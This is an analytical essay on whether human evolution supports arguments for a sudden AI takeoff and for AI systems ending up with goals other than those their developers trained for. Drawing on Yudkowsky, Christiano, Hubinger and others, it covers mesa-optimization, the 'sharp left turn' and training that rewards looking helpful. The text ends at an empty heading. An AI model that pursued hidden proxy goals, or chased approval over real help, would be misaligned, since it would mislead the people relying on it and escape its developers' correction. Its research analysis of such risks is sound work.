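# Arguments from human evolution about the speed of AI takeoff and the difficulty of alignment

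## The two arguments from human evolution and how an analogy is tested

Two well-known arguments about advanced artificial intelligence draw on human evolution. Proponents of the takeoff argument infer that the ability of AI systems may jump suddenly, because human ability pulled far ahead of that of other apes within a few million years, a short time for natural selection. The alignment argument concerns whether AI systems will have the goals their developers intend, which is what "alignment" means in this field. Natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet humans spend much of their lives on other things, and proponents infer that AI systems will not keep the goals that developers train them for.

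Both arguments draw on human evolution but have little else in common. The takeoff argument is about how ability grows as designs improve, while the alignment argument is about what a selection process instills in the minds it produces. A reader can accept either argument without the other.

### The arguments in steps

The takeoff argument runs as follows:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains differ little in design, because the two lineages separated only a few million years ago and natural selection makes few changes in that time.
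2. Humans can nevertheless do vastly more than chimpanzees, in almost every field.
3. So, among the possible designs for a mind, some small changes bring very large gains in general ability.
4. AI developers search among designs of a similar kind, and will probably reach such a change before weaker systems have delivered most of the gain.

Conclusion: AI ability will probably jump well above its earlier trend.

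This version follows Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange between Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky reasons that a chimpanzee carries only genes that served chimpanzee life. He infers that if humans became capable in so many new domains at once, some modest addition to a chimpanzee must be enough to produce those capabilities. In his words, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability".

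Each step can be challenged. A small genetic difference can come with a large physical one, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons while a chimpanzee's has about 28 billion. Step 2 is true of human societies, but a person who grew up alone would not build reactors, so accumulated culture may explain part of the gap. Christiano replies to step 3 that natural selection was not pushing chimpanzees towards the abilities in question, and if he is right, the step is weaker. Step 4 is a forecast about engineering, which facts about apes cannot settle.

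The alignment argument has a similar shape:

1. Natural selection shaped human brains by one criterion, how well their bearers passed on their genes.
2. Those brains do not pursue that criterion. They pursue things that went along with it in ancestral conditions, such as sweet food, sex and company.
3. When humans gained new abilities and new surroundings, including contraception and refined sugar, these pursuits came apart from genetic success, and people kept to the pursuits.
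4. AI developers also shape a network by a criterion that they apply to its behaviour, without choosing the motives inside it.

The conclusion is that a capable AI system will probably pursue goals other than the ones its developers trained it for, and that the difference will show once its abilities or circumstances change.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a supplement on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason for step 2. Human ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition, so natural selection found genes that tied pleasure to the taste of sugar more easily than genes that tied it to nourishment. A critic can object to step 2 that most people do care about children and kin, or to step 3 that the human population has grown enormously under the supposedly mistaken drives. Step 4 matters most because it is the only step that mentions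 AI.

The economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff with Yudkowsky in 2008. Christiano published *Takeoff Speeds* on 24 February 2018. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that Christiano returned to some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. In 2022 the researcher Nate Soares combined the two evolutionary arguments in the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when an AI's abilities generalize widely but its alignment does not. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

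### Fitness, training and optimizers

Natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and the differences affect how many offspring survive. Helpful variants become more common over the generations, and the process involves no foresight.

An individual's own children are only part of what counts, because relatives carry many of the same genes. Biologists therefore speak of inclusive genetic fitness: an individual's success in passing on its genes, counting its effect on relatives' reproduction weighted by relatedness. William Hamilton gave the condition in 1964. A gene that leads its bearer to help a relative will spread if

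r × B > C

where C is the cost to the helper in offspring forgone, B is the relative's gain in extra offspring, and r is their relatedness, 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Take a woman who forgoes one child and thereby enables her sister to raise three more. Here r × B is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so a gene for such help gains ground. The same help to a cousin yields 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, and the gene loses. Childlessness alone therefore does not show that a person has done badly by the criterion of natural selection. One has to know what the person did for kin.

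A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers of a language model start with random parameters and pretrain the network on text. The network takes a passage as input and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word). Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that followed, which is 1.61 if that probability was 20% and 0.69 if it was 50%. Gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, then changes all the parameters slightly in those directions. Developers repeat this over trillions of words.

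A pretrained network can continue almost any kind of text, including kinds nobody wants from an assistant, so developers then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers or carries out tasks, people or automatic checks score the results, and training updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* lists this split between training and use as one difference between gradient descent and human learning.

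The score used to train a network is separate from what forms inside it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) drew the distinction that most later writers use. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through options for those that score high on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. A training run is an optimizer, and the network it produces may be one too. The paper calls the training run the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer; plainer terms are outer optimizer and inner optimizer. In the evolutionary case, natural selection is the outer optimizer and a planning human brain is the inner one.

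Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the goal an inner optimizer pursues and the criterion of the process that produced it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red. The agent scores the same in training whether its goal is to reach the door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may competently head for a red object instead of a door. A difference like this between the situations that shaped a system and those it meets later is called a distribution shift, and step 3 of the alignment argument treats modern life as one for humans.

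### Fast takeoff and discontinuous takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is discontinuous if ability at some point jumps well above its earlier trend. This is separate from how long the takeoff lasts, so a continuous takeoff can still be over in two years.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts takeoffs by duration, with minutes to days counting as fast and decades or centuries as slow. The foundation Open Philanthropy also uses duration but defines the endpoints more exactly, measuring from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Christiano instead uses the order of events, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year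 doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would transform the world economy. Yudkowsky expects growth of about 5% a year until a sudden catastrophe.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, applied the same four-to-one rule to historical estimates of world output and found two periods that would fail it. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. A failure of the rule would therefore have some precedent, although the records for those millennia are thin.

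AI progress can be perfectly smooth and still fail Christiano's test, which matters for the takeoff argument. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes AI that improves steadily but has little effect on total output until it is about to overtake everything else. A reply to the post works out how fast AI output can grow before the test fails. Suppose total output is the sum of AI and human output, and human output stays at 100. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, raising the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about 1 to 100 and the total from 101 to 200, which is almost a doubling and would be a full one with a little human growth. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling comes when it goes from 12.5 to 125. The total has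 risen by barely an eighth in the previous four years, so the takeoff fails the test even though AI output grew at a constant rate.

The reply's author had once estimated a 30% chance of a fast takeoff by this test and now estimated 40–50%, nearly all of it for cases close to the boundary. Takeoff would be slower if people and AI tended to make each other more productive. However, the takeoff argument requires a leap in ability, so a failed output test would not by itself show that the argument is right.

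### What makes an analogy good evidence

Philosophers set out arguments of this kind in a standard form. A source resembles a target in certain known respects, the source has some further feature, and so the target plausibly has it too. Mary Hesse, in work of 1966, arranged source and target in parallel columns. Her layout, filled in for the alignment argument, looks like this:

| | Human evolution (source) | AI training (target) |
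|---|---|---|
| Search process | natural selection | gradient descent |
| What it adjusts | genes | network parameters |
| Criterion | inclusive genetic fitness | training score |
| Product | a human brain | a trained network |
| Further feature | people pursue other things | the system will pursue other goals (inferred) |

Reading across the table gives the similarities between the source and the target. Hesse's main requirement was that the shared features in each column be causally related to the further feature. Paul Bartha's 2010 account also emphasizes this connection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Bartha requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the further one, some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known critical difference between the two.

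Counting similarities is not enough to test an analogy. Among swans, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody concludes that congruent line segments do too. A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that Mars might support simple life. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica, but ancient Mars is the better candidate because cold hinders life.

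A drug discovery from 1934 is an example of a good analogy. The pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds chemically similar to morphine when he saw that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect known only from morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The analogy was good because the two drugs were similar in their chemistry and their action in the body, which pain relief depends on.

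Hesse's causal requirement is somewhat too strict, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link. But he had observed the twelve correlations closely, and he ended by calling for an experiment to test the prediction.

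The weight of both evolutionary arguments depends on why the human outcome came about. Human drives may have missed their target because they formed in animals that could not yet represent nutrition or reproduction. If so, the order of events in AI training is a critical difference, because a pretrained language model has absorbed a great deal about honesty and helpfulness before reinforcement learning begins. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also offers a cause that would still apply to such a model. Training data may fit "do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes people say it was helpful" equally well, whatever the network already understands. The takeoff argument similarly depends on what gave humans their advantage in ability. If it was a better general-purpose algorithm in the brain, AI developers might stumble on one too, whereas an advantage that came from culture would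 have quite different implications for systems that start by reading most of what humans have written.

### Evidence, proof of possibility, source of hypotheses

People use analogies with evolution for three purposes, and the standard of proof differs greatly between them.

When the human case is used as direct evidence, it has to make a claim about AI more probable. This is the most demanding use of the analogy, and Hesse's and Bartha's conditions matter most for it.

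An existence proof needs far less. If a search that selected for one thing once produced minds that pursue something else, then that outcome can occur, however little natural selection resembles gradient descent. Hubinger and colleagues claim little more than this. In a footnote they call their evolutionary example an "evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, add that they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny, and rest their case on other arguments. An existence proof can also supply a rough bound. Ajeya Cotra, in a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, used an estimate of about 10^41 arithmetic operations for the whole of evolution from the earliest animals to modern humans, which others read as an upper limit on what human-level AI should require. But this does not show that intelligence is easy to find, because anyone who asks the question lives on a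 planet where intelligence evolved, however improbable that was.

An analogy used as a source of hypotheses only has to suggest something worth checking. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* similarly distinguishes conceptual from predictive analogical reasoning. Darwin wrote that the comparison with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and he then tested the hypothesis against a large number of facts. Some defenders of the alignment argument now use evolution in the same way. They say that thinking about evolution helps researchers notice features of AI training that could produce unwanted goals, and that researchers can then forget evolution and study the training. This position is reasonable, but people who hold it cannot also claim that the human case itself makes misaligned AI likely.

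### How far a single case can move a belief

For the first of these uses, direct evidence, Bayes' rule puts limits on the effect of one observation. In terms of odds,

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Let the hypothesis be that small design changes will bring sudden large gains in AI ability, and the observation be the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The top of the ratio cannot exceed 1. The bottom depends on rival explanations, such as Christiano's. Suppose his explanation has probability q whether or not the hypothesis is true, and that it would produce the gap unaided. Then the bottom of the ratio is at least q, and the whole ratio is at most 1/q. Christiano made the point in words in 2018: the prior probability of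 his explanation caps the possible update about the nature of intelligence. For someone who starts at 20%, the caps are these:

| Probability of the rival explanation (q) | Largest likelihood ratio | Highest resulting belief |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 71% |
| 25% | 4 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 24% |

Much of the disagreement about the takeoff argument is about the value of q. The human case can justify a large update towards fast takeoff for someone who finds Christiano's explanation far-fetched, but hardly any update for someone who finds it as likely as not. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay that examines his reply at length, ends with only a small update towards very fast takeoff.

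The alignment argument rests on a single case. In *The Standard Analogy*, an invented dialogue, the pessimistic speaker calls evolution "our only example" of an outer process that produced an inner general intelligence. Suppose that such processes produce mismatched goals nine times in ten on a gloomy view, and three times in ten on a hopeful view. One observed mismatch then favours the gloomy view by a factor of 0.9/0.3 = 3, which raises a person's confidence in it from 50% to 75%. No second case is known, but an independent one that also showed a mismatch would raise that confidence to 90%.

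Even the 75% assumes that evolution and gradient descent belong to the same class of process. Suppose there is only an even chance that they do, and that if they do not, the human mismatch was 60% likely on either view. The ratio then drops to 0.75/0.45, or about 1.7, and the resulting belief falls to 62.5%. The numbers are invented, but they show how doubts about mechanism weaken the evidence. Philosophers accept that one case can sometimes justify a general conclusion. Nancy Cartwright's example is a careful experiment in which the scientist controls the materials and knows the background conditions well, but human evolution offers neither advantage.

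Everyone in the debate has always known that humans evolved, so this fact can't raise anyone's probabilities the way new evidence ordinarily would. The calculation is best treated as an exercise that estimates how far people should change their probabilities if they had left out the human case and now took it into account.

### Three levels of comparison

"Evolution" can refer to several things in these debates. Anson Ho's 2021 survey of arguments about takeoff lists fourteen comparisons, seven similarities and seven differences, and sorts them by level: the outer process, which is the search that produces an intelligent system; the inner process, which is how that system works; and effects, which are what the system achieves in the world.

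Christiano's point about what natural selection was selecting for belongs to the outer process. The comparison between the number of neurons in a brain and the number of parameters in a network belongs to the inner process, and the short time in which humans came to dominate the planet is an effect. Some comparisons belong to two levels. Ho also scored each comparison from 1 to 5 for confidence that it was correctly classified as a similarity or a difference. The comparison of timescales got a 4, and the order in which skills appear got a 1 (language came late in human evolution and early in the development of AI).

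The takeoff argument has to move between levels. It infers something about the inner workings of minds from an effect, human dominance, and then applies the result to a different outer process. Ho trusted such comparisons more as reasons to take an idea seriously than as sources of numbers, and thought much more evidence would be needed before evolution could serve as evidence in a stricter sense.

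Writers also disagree about which parts of the two histories correspond. Hubinger and colleagues pair natural selection with gradient descent, and the brain with the trained network. Steven Byrnes, from whom Ho took the outer and inner levels, pairs natural selection with human researchers' search for better architectures and algorithms, and gradient descent with the learning within a brain during one lifetime. If Byrnes's pairing is right, human evolution is mainly evidence about how AI researchers discover new learning algorithms. Step 4 of the alignment argument then loses its support, because it requires gradient descent to correspond to natural selection.

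## From the gap between humans and apes to sudden gains in AI

Yudkowsky made an early version of the takeoff argument in blog posts for his 2008 debate with Hanson. *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have seen the whole history of the universe but never an intelligence, and who are watching early humans begin to talk. The Believer expects brains to design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic answers that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with these humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The Skeptic's forecast proved wrong, and Yudkowsky uses it to argue against the assumption that nearly equal designs produce nearly equal results.

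The Believer has several guesses about why the assumption fails. Learning might compound over a long childhood, or slightly better abstraction might let a mind search for ideas much faster. Thought might also have a threshold, so that adding one missing part makes a difference like that between walking and flying. In the comments, Yudkowsky conceded that this was a surface analogy and proved nothing. Its purpose was to stop readers from dismissing an outcome because it sounds absurd.

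A commenter pointed out that genes hardly ever cross between species. Once early humans had a useful change in the brain, chimpanzees could not acquire it, whereas human inventions spread to rivals through talk and imitation. If AI developers copy one another as other firms do, the leader's advantage over the next-best system should be much smaller than humans' advantage over chimpanzees, even if the gain is just as sudden.

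Nine days later, in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the gap only "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence. The two lineages had been apart long enough for much complex adaptation, so the human advantage could be the sum of a long cascade of changes. It can't literally have come from adding a missing part to an otherwise complete machine, because under natural selection every stage has to work on its own. He cited two pieces of evidence for a threshold: the similar gross anatomy of the two brains, and an apparently sudden improvement in human artefacts some tens of thousands of years ago. He added that none of this might apply to AI systems built by programmers. His tone was far more confident in 2021, though the facts about apes had changed little.

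### Whether better brains brought diminishing returns

Yudkowsky's longest treatment, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), relies mainly on a different inference about the same ancestors. It considers returns, or how much further improvement each additional unit of brain tissue or natural selection produced. Yudkowsky argues that returns were not shrinking fast as brains approached the human level. If they had been, AI developers might expect to struggle near that level too.

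A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he thinks size explains little of the gap between the two species. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of an early hominin such as *Australopithecus* had been enough to produce humans, they would have appeared much sooner. He concludes that most of the difference lies in how the brain processes information.

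The growth of the brain is still informative. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19%, and further thinking was of little use, natural selection should have favored a smaller brain that used less energy. Hominin brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that improvements in the brain's design made extra brain tissue more valuable, so selection favored larger brains.

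He also argues from timing. By his figures, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. He admits that these three species do not mark equal amounts of improvement, so he adds an argument from the absence of rivals. If returns were shrinking, the leading species would slow down and others would catch up. Millions of species are poisonous, and none dominates the rest by having far better poison, but only one species builds technology.

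Natural selection may have acted on brains much more strongly in hominins than in other apes. In that case a great deal of selection could have bought rather little improvement. Yudkowsky answers with two standard results from population genetics. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and if it does spread, the process takes about

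2 × ln(N) / s generations

in a population of N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation worth 3% has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. One worth 0.3% has a 0.6% chance and needs 8,750. So if each successive improvement to the brain had brought much less benefit than the one before, natural selection would have nearly stopped making them.

However, the formula sets a minimum for gains in fitness, while the argument depends on a minimum for gains in ability, and a large gain in one can come with a small gain in the other. Yudkowsky mentions that John von Neumann, reputedly the cleverest mathematician of the twentieth century, had one child. Conversely, if everyone wants to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverest, a tiny gain in ability brings a large gain in offspring. Yudkowsky allows for this and still finds constant or rising returns the most natural reading. That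 seems fair as a rejection of steeply falling returns. But he also concedes that stronger selection could explain the apparent acceleration of brain growth, in which case returns were merely constant.

Constant returns are enough for his conclusion because an AI could feed its gains back into its own improvement. *Hard Takeoff* gives the simplest version of the mathematics. Under steady pressure from outside, ability y grows in a straight line, y = m × t, where t is time and m is a constant. If ability itself does the improving, then

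dy/dt = m × y, and so y = e^(m × t) for a starting ability of 1,

which is exponential growth. Yudkowsky expected the loop either to die out or to run away, since a gentle takeoff would need a law of diminishing returns of just the right strength. A commenter replied that the equation draws no such line. If m is 0.1 per year, ability doubles every seven years; if m is 10, it doubles every 25 days; and m can take any value between. Hominin history supplies no value of m for AI.

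So the argument from returns gives a reason to expect progress to continue past the human level and perhaps to accelerate. But someone who accepts the whole argument could still expect a continuous takeoff rather than a jump.

### Christiano's reply from changing selection

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, accepts that humans pulled away from chimpanzees quickly but attributes this to a change in what natural selection favored. Natural selection improves whatever raises reproductive success in present conditions. A chimpanzee's success depends very little on designing technology, doing science or accumulating knowledge, so natural selection had hardly acted on those abilities. Simple changes that would have improved them enormously could therefore go unused for millions of years. When conditions changed and these abilities began to affect survival in one lineage, natural selection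 produced the easy improvements one after another. The abilities could have improved quickly in this way without any jump in fitness, which is what natural selection had been improving throughout.

Unlike evolution, AI developers want useful systems from the start. If a simple change makes a system much more useful, somebody will adopt it early, so few easy improvements will accumulate and usefulness should rise continuously. Astral Codex Ten compares the chimpanzee to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. Sales jump from almost nothing to millions of units on the day the company opens one, but a company that cared about profit would have opened one much sooner.

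One could object that natural selection was always optimizing for fitness, and that intelligence turned out to increase fitness greatly. Christiano answers that natural selection cannot look ahead to the skills that will matter to distant descendants, and that human intelligence benefits groups far more than individuals. A person who passes on a good technique gains little from doing so, so selection among individuals barely rewards sharing it. He also notes that humans outperform chimpanzees by a much smaller margin at the tasks for which natural selection shaped chimpanzees.

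Yudkowsky had come close to this idea. *Hard Takeoff* considers the possibility that the last important change was in motivation, with more curious individuals putting existing brainpower to new uses. In that case, he wrote, AI development would show no such jump, and AI would be effective at earlier stages than human evolution suggests. Christiano draws the same conclusion from his own account. An AI with roughly a chimpanzee's sophistication would be more useful than a chimpanzee, because its developers would have directed that sophistication toward useful work.

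### A worked example of a jump that is not a jump

In a hypothetical lineage, technological ability starts at a score of 1. For 60 million years natural selection does not act on this ability, which rises by 1% per million years as a by-product of other changes. Then tools begin to affect survival, and the score rises by 20% every 100,000 years for 3 million years.

| Million years before the end | Does selection favour the ability? | Score |
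|---|---|---|
| 63 | no | 1.0 |
| 43 | no | 1.2 |
| 23 | no | 1.5 |
| 3 | begins to | 1.8 |
| 2 | yes | 11 |
| 1 | yes | 70 |
| 0 | yes | 431 |

Over the long record, the score rises about 22% every 20 million years and then multiplies by 237 in 3 million years, a jump far above the earlier trend. But no single step in those 3 million years is larger than 20%.

If developers instead reward the same ability from the beginning, and each round of development raises the score by 20%, the score passes 10 in round 13, 100 in round 26 and 431 in round 34. People would have moderately capable systems for most of the process, as Christiano expects.

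But if each round took only a week, 34 rounds would take eight months, so Christiano's reply does not rule out a takeoff that is fast in calendar time. The reply also assumes the 20% steps. If a single 55-fold leap replaced 22 of the lineage's 30 steps, the final score would be almost the same, and we could not distinguish the two histories using a record with entries millions of years apart. The reply therefore weakens the evidence for a jump but does not provide evidence of smoothness. For that, Christiano relies on the history of technology, where he thinks large leaps in performance are uncommon.

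*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a reply to Christiano, argues that human evolution is still weak evidence for jumps in AI ability. Natural selection moves by small steps, so if ability changed rapidly along its path, some small changes in design must produce large gains in ability. A search that optimizes directly for ability should find such changes more often than one that optimizes for something else, as natural selection did.

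Rapid change does not imply cliffs. The change from apes to humans was rapid by geological standards, but a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. If ability rose a thousandfold over 250,000 generations, it rose by an average of 0.003% per generation. The average gain per genetic change would be larger, but still not a cliff. If a mutation that raised fitness by 3% took 875 generations to spread, about 285 of them could have spread one after another, and each would have had to improve ability by 2.4% to produce the thousandfold total. Many more could have spread at the same time. These averages do not rule out a cliff somewhere along the way, but the size of the gap does not require one.

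The same post makes a better objection that developers do not aim at intelligence directly either. They improve scores on narrow tests used as proxies for it, and nobody has a true measure. If the tests miss something important, AI development could resemble natural selection more than Christiano allows.

### Whether developers would overlook a simple change

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo estimated the probability of the two claims behind Christiano's reply. He gave about a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and about a 30% chance that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple change that would make their systems much more capable. Christiano needs both claims to be true, and a reader calculated that if they are independent, his reply has only a 15% chance of succeeding (0.5 × 0.3). Ngo updated much less than this figure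 suggests, because he doubted that the two questions had captured the disagreement properly, and they left out most of what bears on takeoff.

Ngo considered three explanations for the lack of advanced culture in other animals. He gave 40% to culture being useful only once a species has other skills, and 15% to cultural skills being too complex to evolve without those other skills. He gave the remaining 45% to the explanation that supports Christiano's argument, that culture would have been useful but natural selection failed to favour it. The first steps bring an individual little benefit, because language is useless to a lone speaker and listeners may not reciprocate when given honest information. However, Ngo observed that other animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar obstacles, often starting among kin.

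His doubts about developers are more important for AI. Whole research communities have neglected good ideas. For example, AI researchers neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* described the limits of simple ones. Ngo asked whether anyone would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it, and he suspected that no one would have.

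He also thought AI differs from most technologies in ways that make an oversight more likely or more serious. Developers understand little of what training does inside a network, so they have poor intuitions about what it lacks. They may be unable to specify the abilities they want, and so train on whatever they can measure and hope the skills generalize. Their computing power also keeps growing while an idea remains undiscovered.

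The effect of that growth depends on how ideas and computing power combine. If one can substitute for the other, steady growth in computing power keeps performance rising between new ideas. If they multiply each other's effect, an idea discovered later causes a bigger jump. Suppose performance equals computing power raised to the power 0.3, and a new idea raises the exponent to 0.5. With 10,000 units of computing power, the idea improves performance about sixfold, from 16 to 100. If the idea arrives only when there are 100 million units, it improves performance about fortyfold, from 251 to 10,000. This jump occurs even though developers have aimed at performance throughout.

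Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defended Christiano in the discussion that followed. He thought Christiano's argument was about what natural selection was selecting for, and that Ngo had mistaken it for an argument about how clever natural selection was. He argued that even developers as blind as natural selection would produce continuous progress if they kept the systems that proved most useful. Shah compared natural selection to a physics student who eventually needs abstract algebra for a research problem and learns it quickly, thanks to years of practice with related mathematics. The student's algebra improves abruptly, but it would be odd to attribute this to an oversight in their education, because they were studying physics.

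Ngo answered that culture eventually increases fitness a great deal, so the delay can be described either as natural selection optimizing for something else or as it optimizing poorly for fitness. Shah agreed that neither description was false but found the second useless for prediction. They then considered a thought experiment in which monkeys are bred for progress towards a technological civilization. Shah expected the monkeys' path to be much smoother than the human one, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way.

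Shah is right about chimpanzees, since one with a trace of culture may have no more offspring than its neighbours, and then natural selection cannot favour the trait. His answer is less convincing about developers, because it assumes that each small step in the right direction makes a system a little more useful. Neural networks gave many researchers poor results for years before they gave excellent ones. According to Ngo, Christiano responded that such failures affect individual projects but have not so far affected the machine-learning community as a whole. Ngo's worry is mostly theoretical if Christiano is right about the history of AI. Otherwise, the contrast between developers and natural selection is much weaker.

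### The exchange of 2021

Yudkowsky's answer came three years after *Takeoff speeds*. In Yudkowsky and Christiano he agrees that evolution never selected for technological ability, and he thinks this helps his case. Building a nuclear power station takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and no animal could have evolved a separate talent for each before the first station existed. Humans built one with brains that had evolved for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting each other. Some feature of those brains also worked in fields that had played no part in shaping them. In his view chimpanzees are useless at technology because they lack that generality, whatever evolution selected for.

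A lack of selection for technological ability can explain why it came late, but does not by itself explain why so many abilities appeared together. Christiano's account supposes that simple changes to a chimpanzee would make it much better at technology and science. He and Yudkowsky therefore both think that small changes can bring large and broad gains in a design not tuned for those skills, but Christiano denies that AI developers will be working with such a design.

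Yudkowsky concedes that the growth of generality should look "at least somewhat different" when people aim for it, and that gradient descent already produces systems with broad but shallow competence. But he argues that different circumstances don't imply smooth progress. For world output to double over four years before a sudden takeoff, developers would have to find techniques general enough to transform the economy and then take years to find anything more general. He says Christiano presents this specific prediction as a default.

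Christiano gave his positive reasons in the live discussion. He expects AI to contribute more and more to research until it matches the human contribution, and he expects progress to still be moving at a familiar pace at that crossover. After an AI that makes the whole field twice as fast, another doubling might follow six months later and a third three months after that. He thinks cultural change overtook biological evolution in the same way, when the two were equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when in hominin history that happened. Christiano had no date to offer, and a crossover that took 10,000 years would be invisible on the timescale that makes the human case look sudden.

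They also differed about how thoroughly developers search for better approaches. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, improved abruptly on earlier programs. Christiano thought such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field of individual programmers, and should become rare once the industry has spent trillions of dollars on research. Yudkowsky replied that inventors often work where few others are looking. Before 1903 the world spent heavily on transport but very little on anything like the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Similarly, a huge AI industry could leave only one small team working on the decisive approach.

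Yudkowsky's other model of a jump is a nuclear pile. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, a pulse of neutrons shrinks to about 0.005% of its original size after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. A tiny change in the pile can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into a runaway one. Astral Codex Ten questions whether the comparison fits AI, since improvements to a program aren't lost the way neutrons are, so any AI that can keep improving itself is past the threshold in some sense. The pile illustrates how a threshold works, but neither it nor the gap between humans and apes can establish whether AI research has one.

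The two men ended the discussion without agreeing on a test, because both expected fairly steady economic growth until late in the process. Three months later they bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, could not say how the bet related to their disagreement about takeoff. Christiano had convinced Alexander that the comparison with chimpanzees is weak evidence.

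### Observers always find that intelligence evolved

Many people also take the human case to show that general intelligence is fairly easy to find. Natural selection produced it without foresight, they argue, so engineers should be able to as well. In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the main difficulty with this argument, which also came up with Cotra's forecast. Intelligent observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so they would find that it had evolved on their own planet even if that was very unlikely.

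Under one hypothesis, intelligence evolves on one habitable planet in ten, and under another, on one in a billion. If the universe has enough planets, observers exist under both hypotheses, and all of them find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. Because this observation is certain either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation shouldn't change anyone's probabilities. Some philosophers disagree because they hold that a person's existence favours hypotheses with more observers, which would strongly favour the first. Others reject that way of counting, partly because it favours universes with more observers regardless of any other evidence.

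The difficulty weakens any estimate that treats evolution on Earth as a typical run. Cotra's figure of 10^41 operations is for a planet where the search succeeded. If only one such search in a billion succeeds and failed searches use as many operations, repeating the search blindly until it succeeded would take about 10^50 operations on average. Engineers do not search blindly, so their prospects depend on their methods, and the success of natural selection is little evidence of how well those methods will work.

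This matters less for the speed of the final step. All observers belong to an intelligent species, but the last stretch of their evolution need not have been short. The length of that stretch can differ from one inhabited planet to another, so it can serve as evidence.

Suppose that once ape-like brains existed, getting from there to technology took a very improbable accident, and that the planet stayed habitable for another billion years. On the rare planets where the accident happened, it would be about equally likely to have happened at any point in that billion years, so the chance of it happening in the first 20 million would be 2%. If the step was easy for natural selection, it would be expected to happen early. On Earth it took roughly 20 million years or less, which suggests that it was fairly easy. The argument is rough, because the result depends on the date from which the years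 are counted, but selection effects do not cancel it.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky uses the same short stretch of evolution to forecast AI progress. If developers needed eighty years to reach AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them take ninety more to reach *Homo sapiens*, since natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to reach *Homo erectus* and under two million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. He says the argument's weak point is that the early part might be vastly easier for engineers than it was for natural selection, and the last part only slightly easier. Progress could then get harder for engineers near the end, even though it did not for natural selection.

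### Which steps survive

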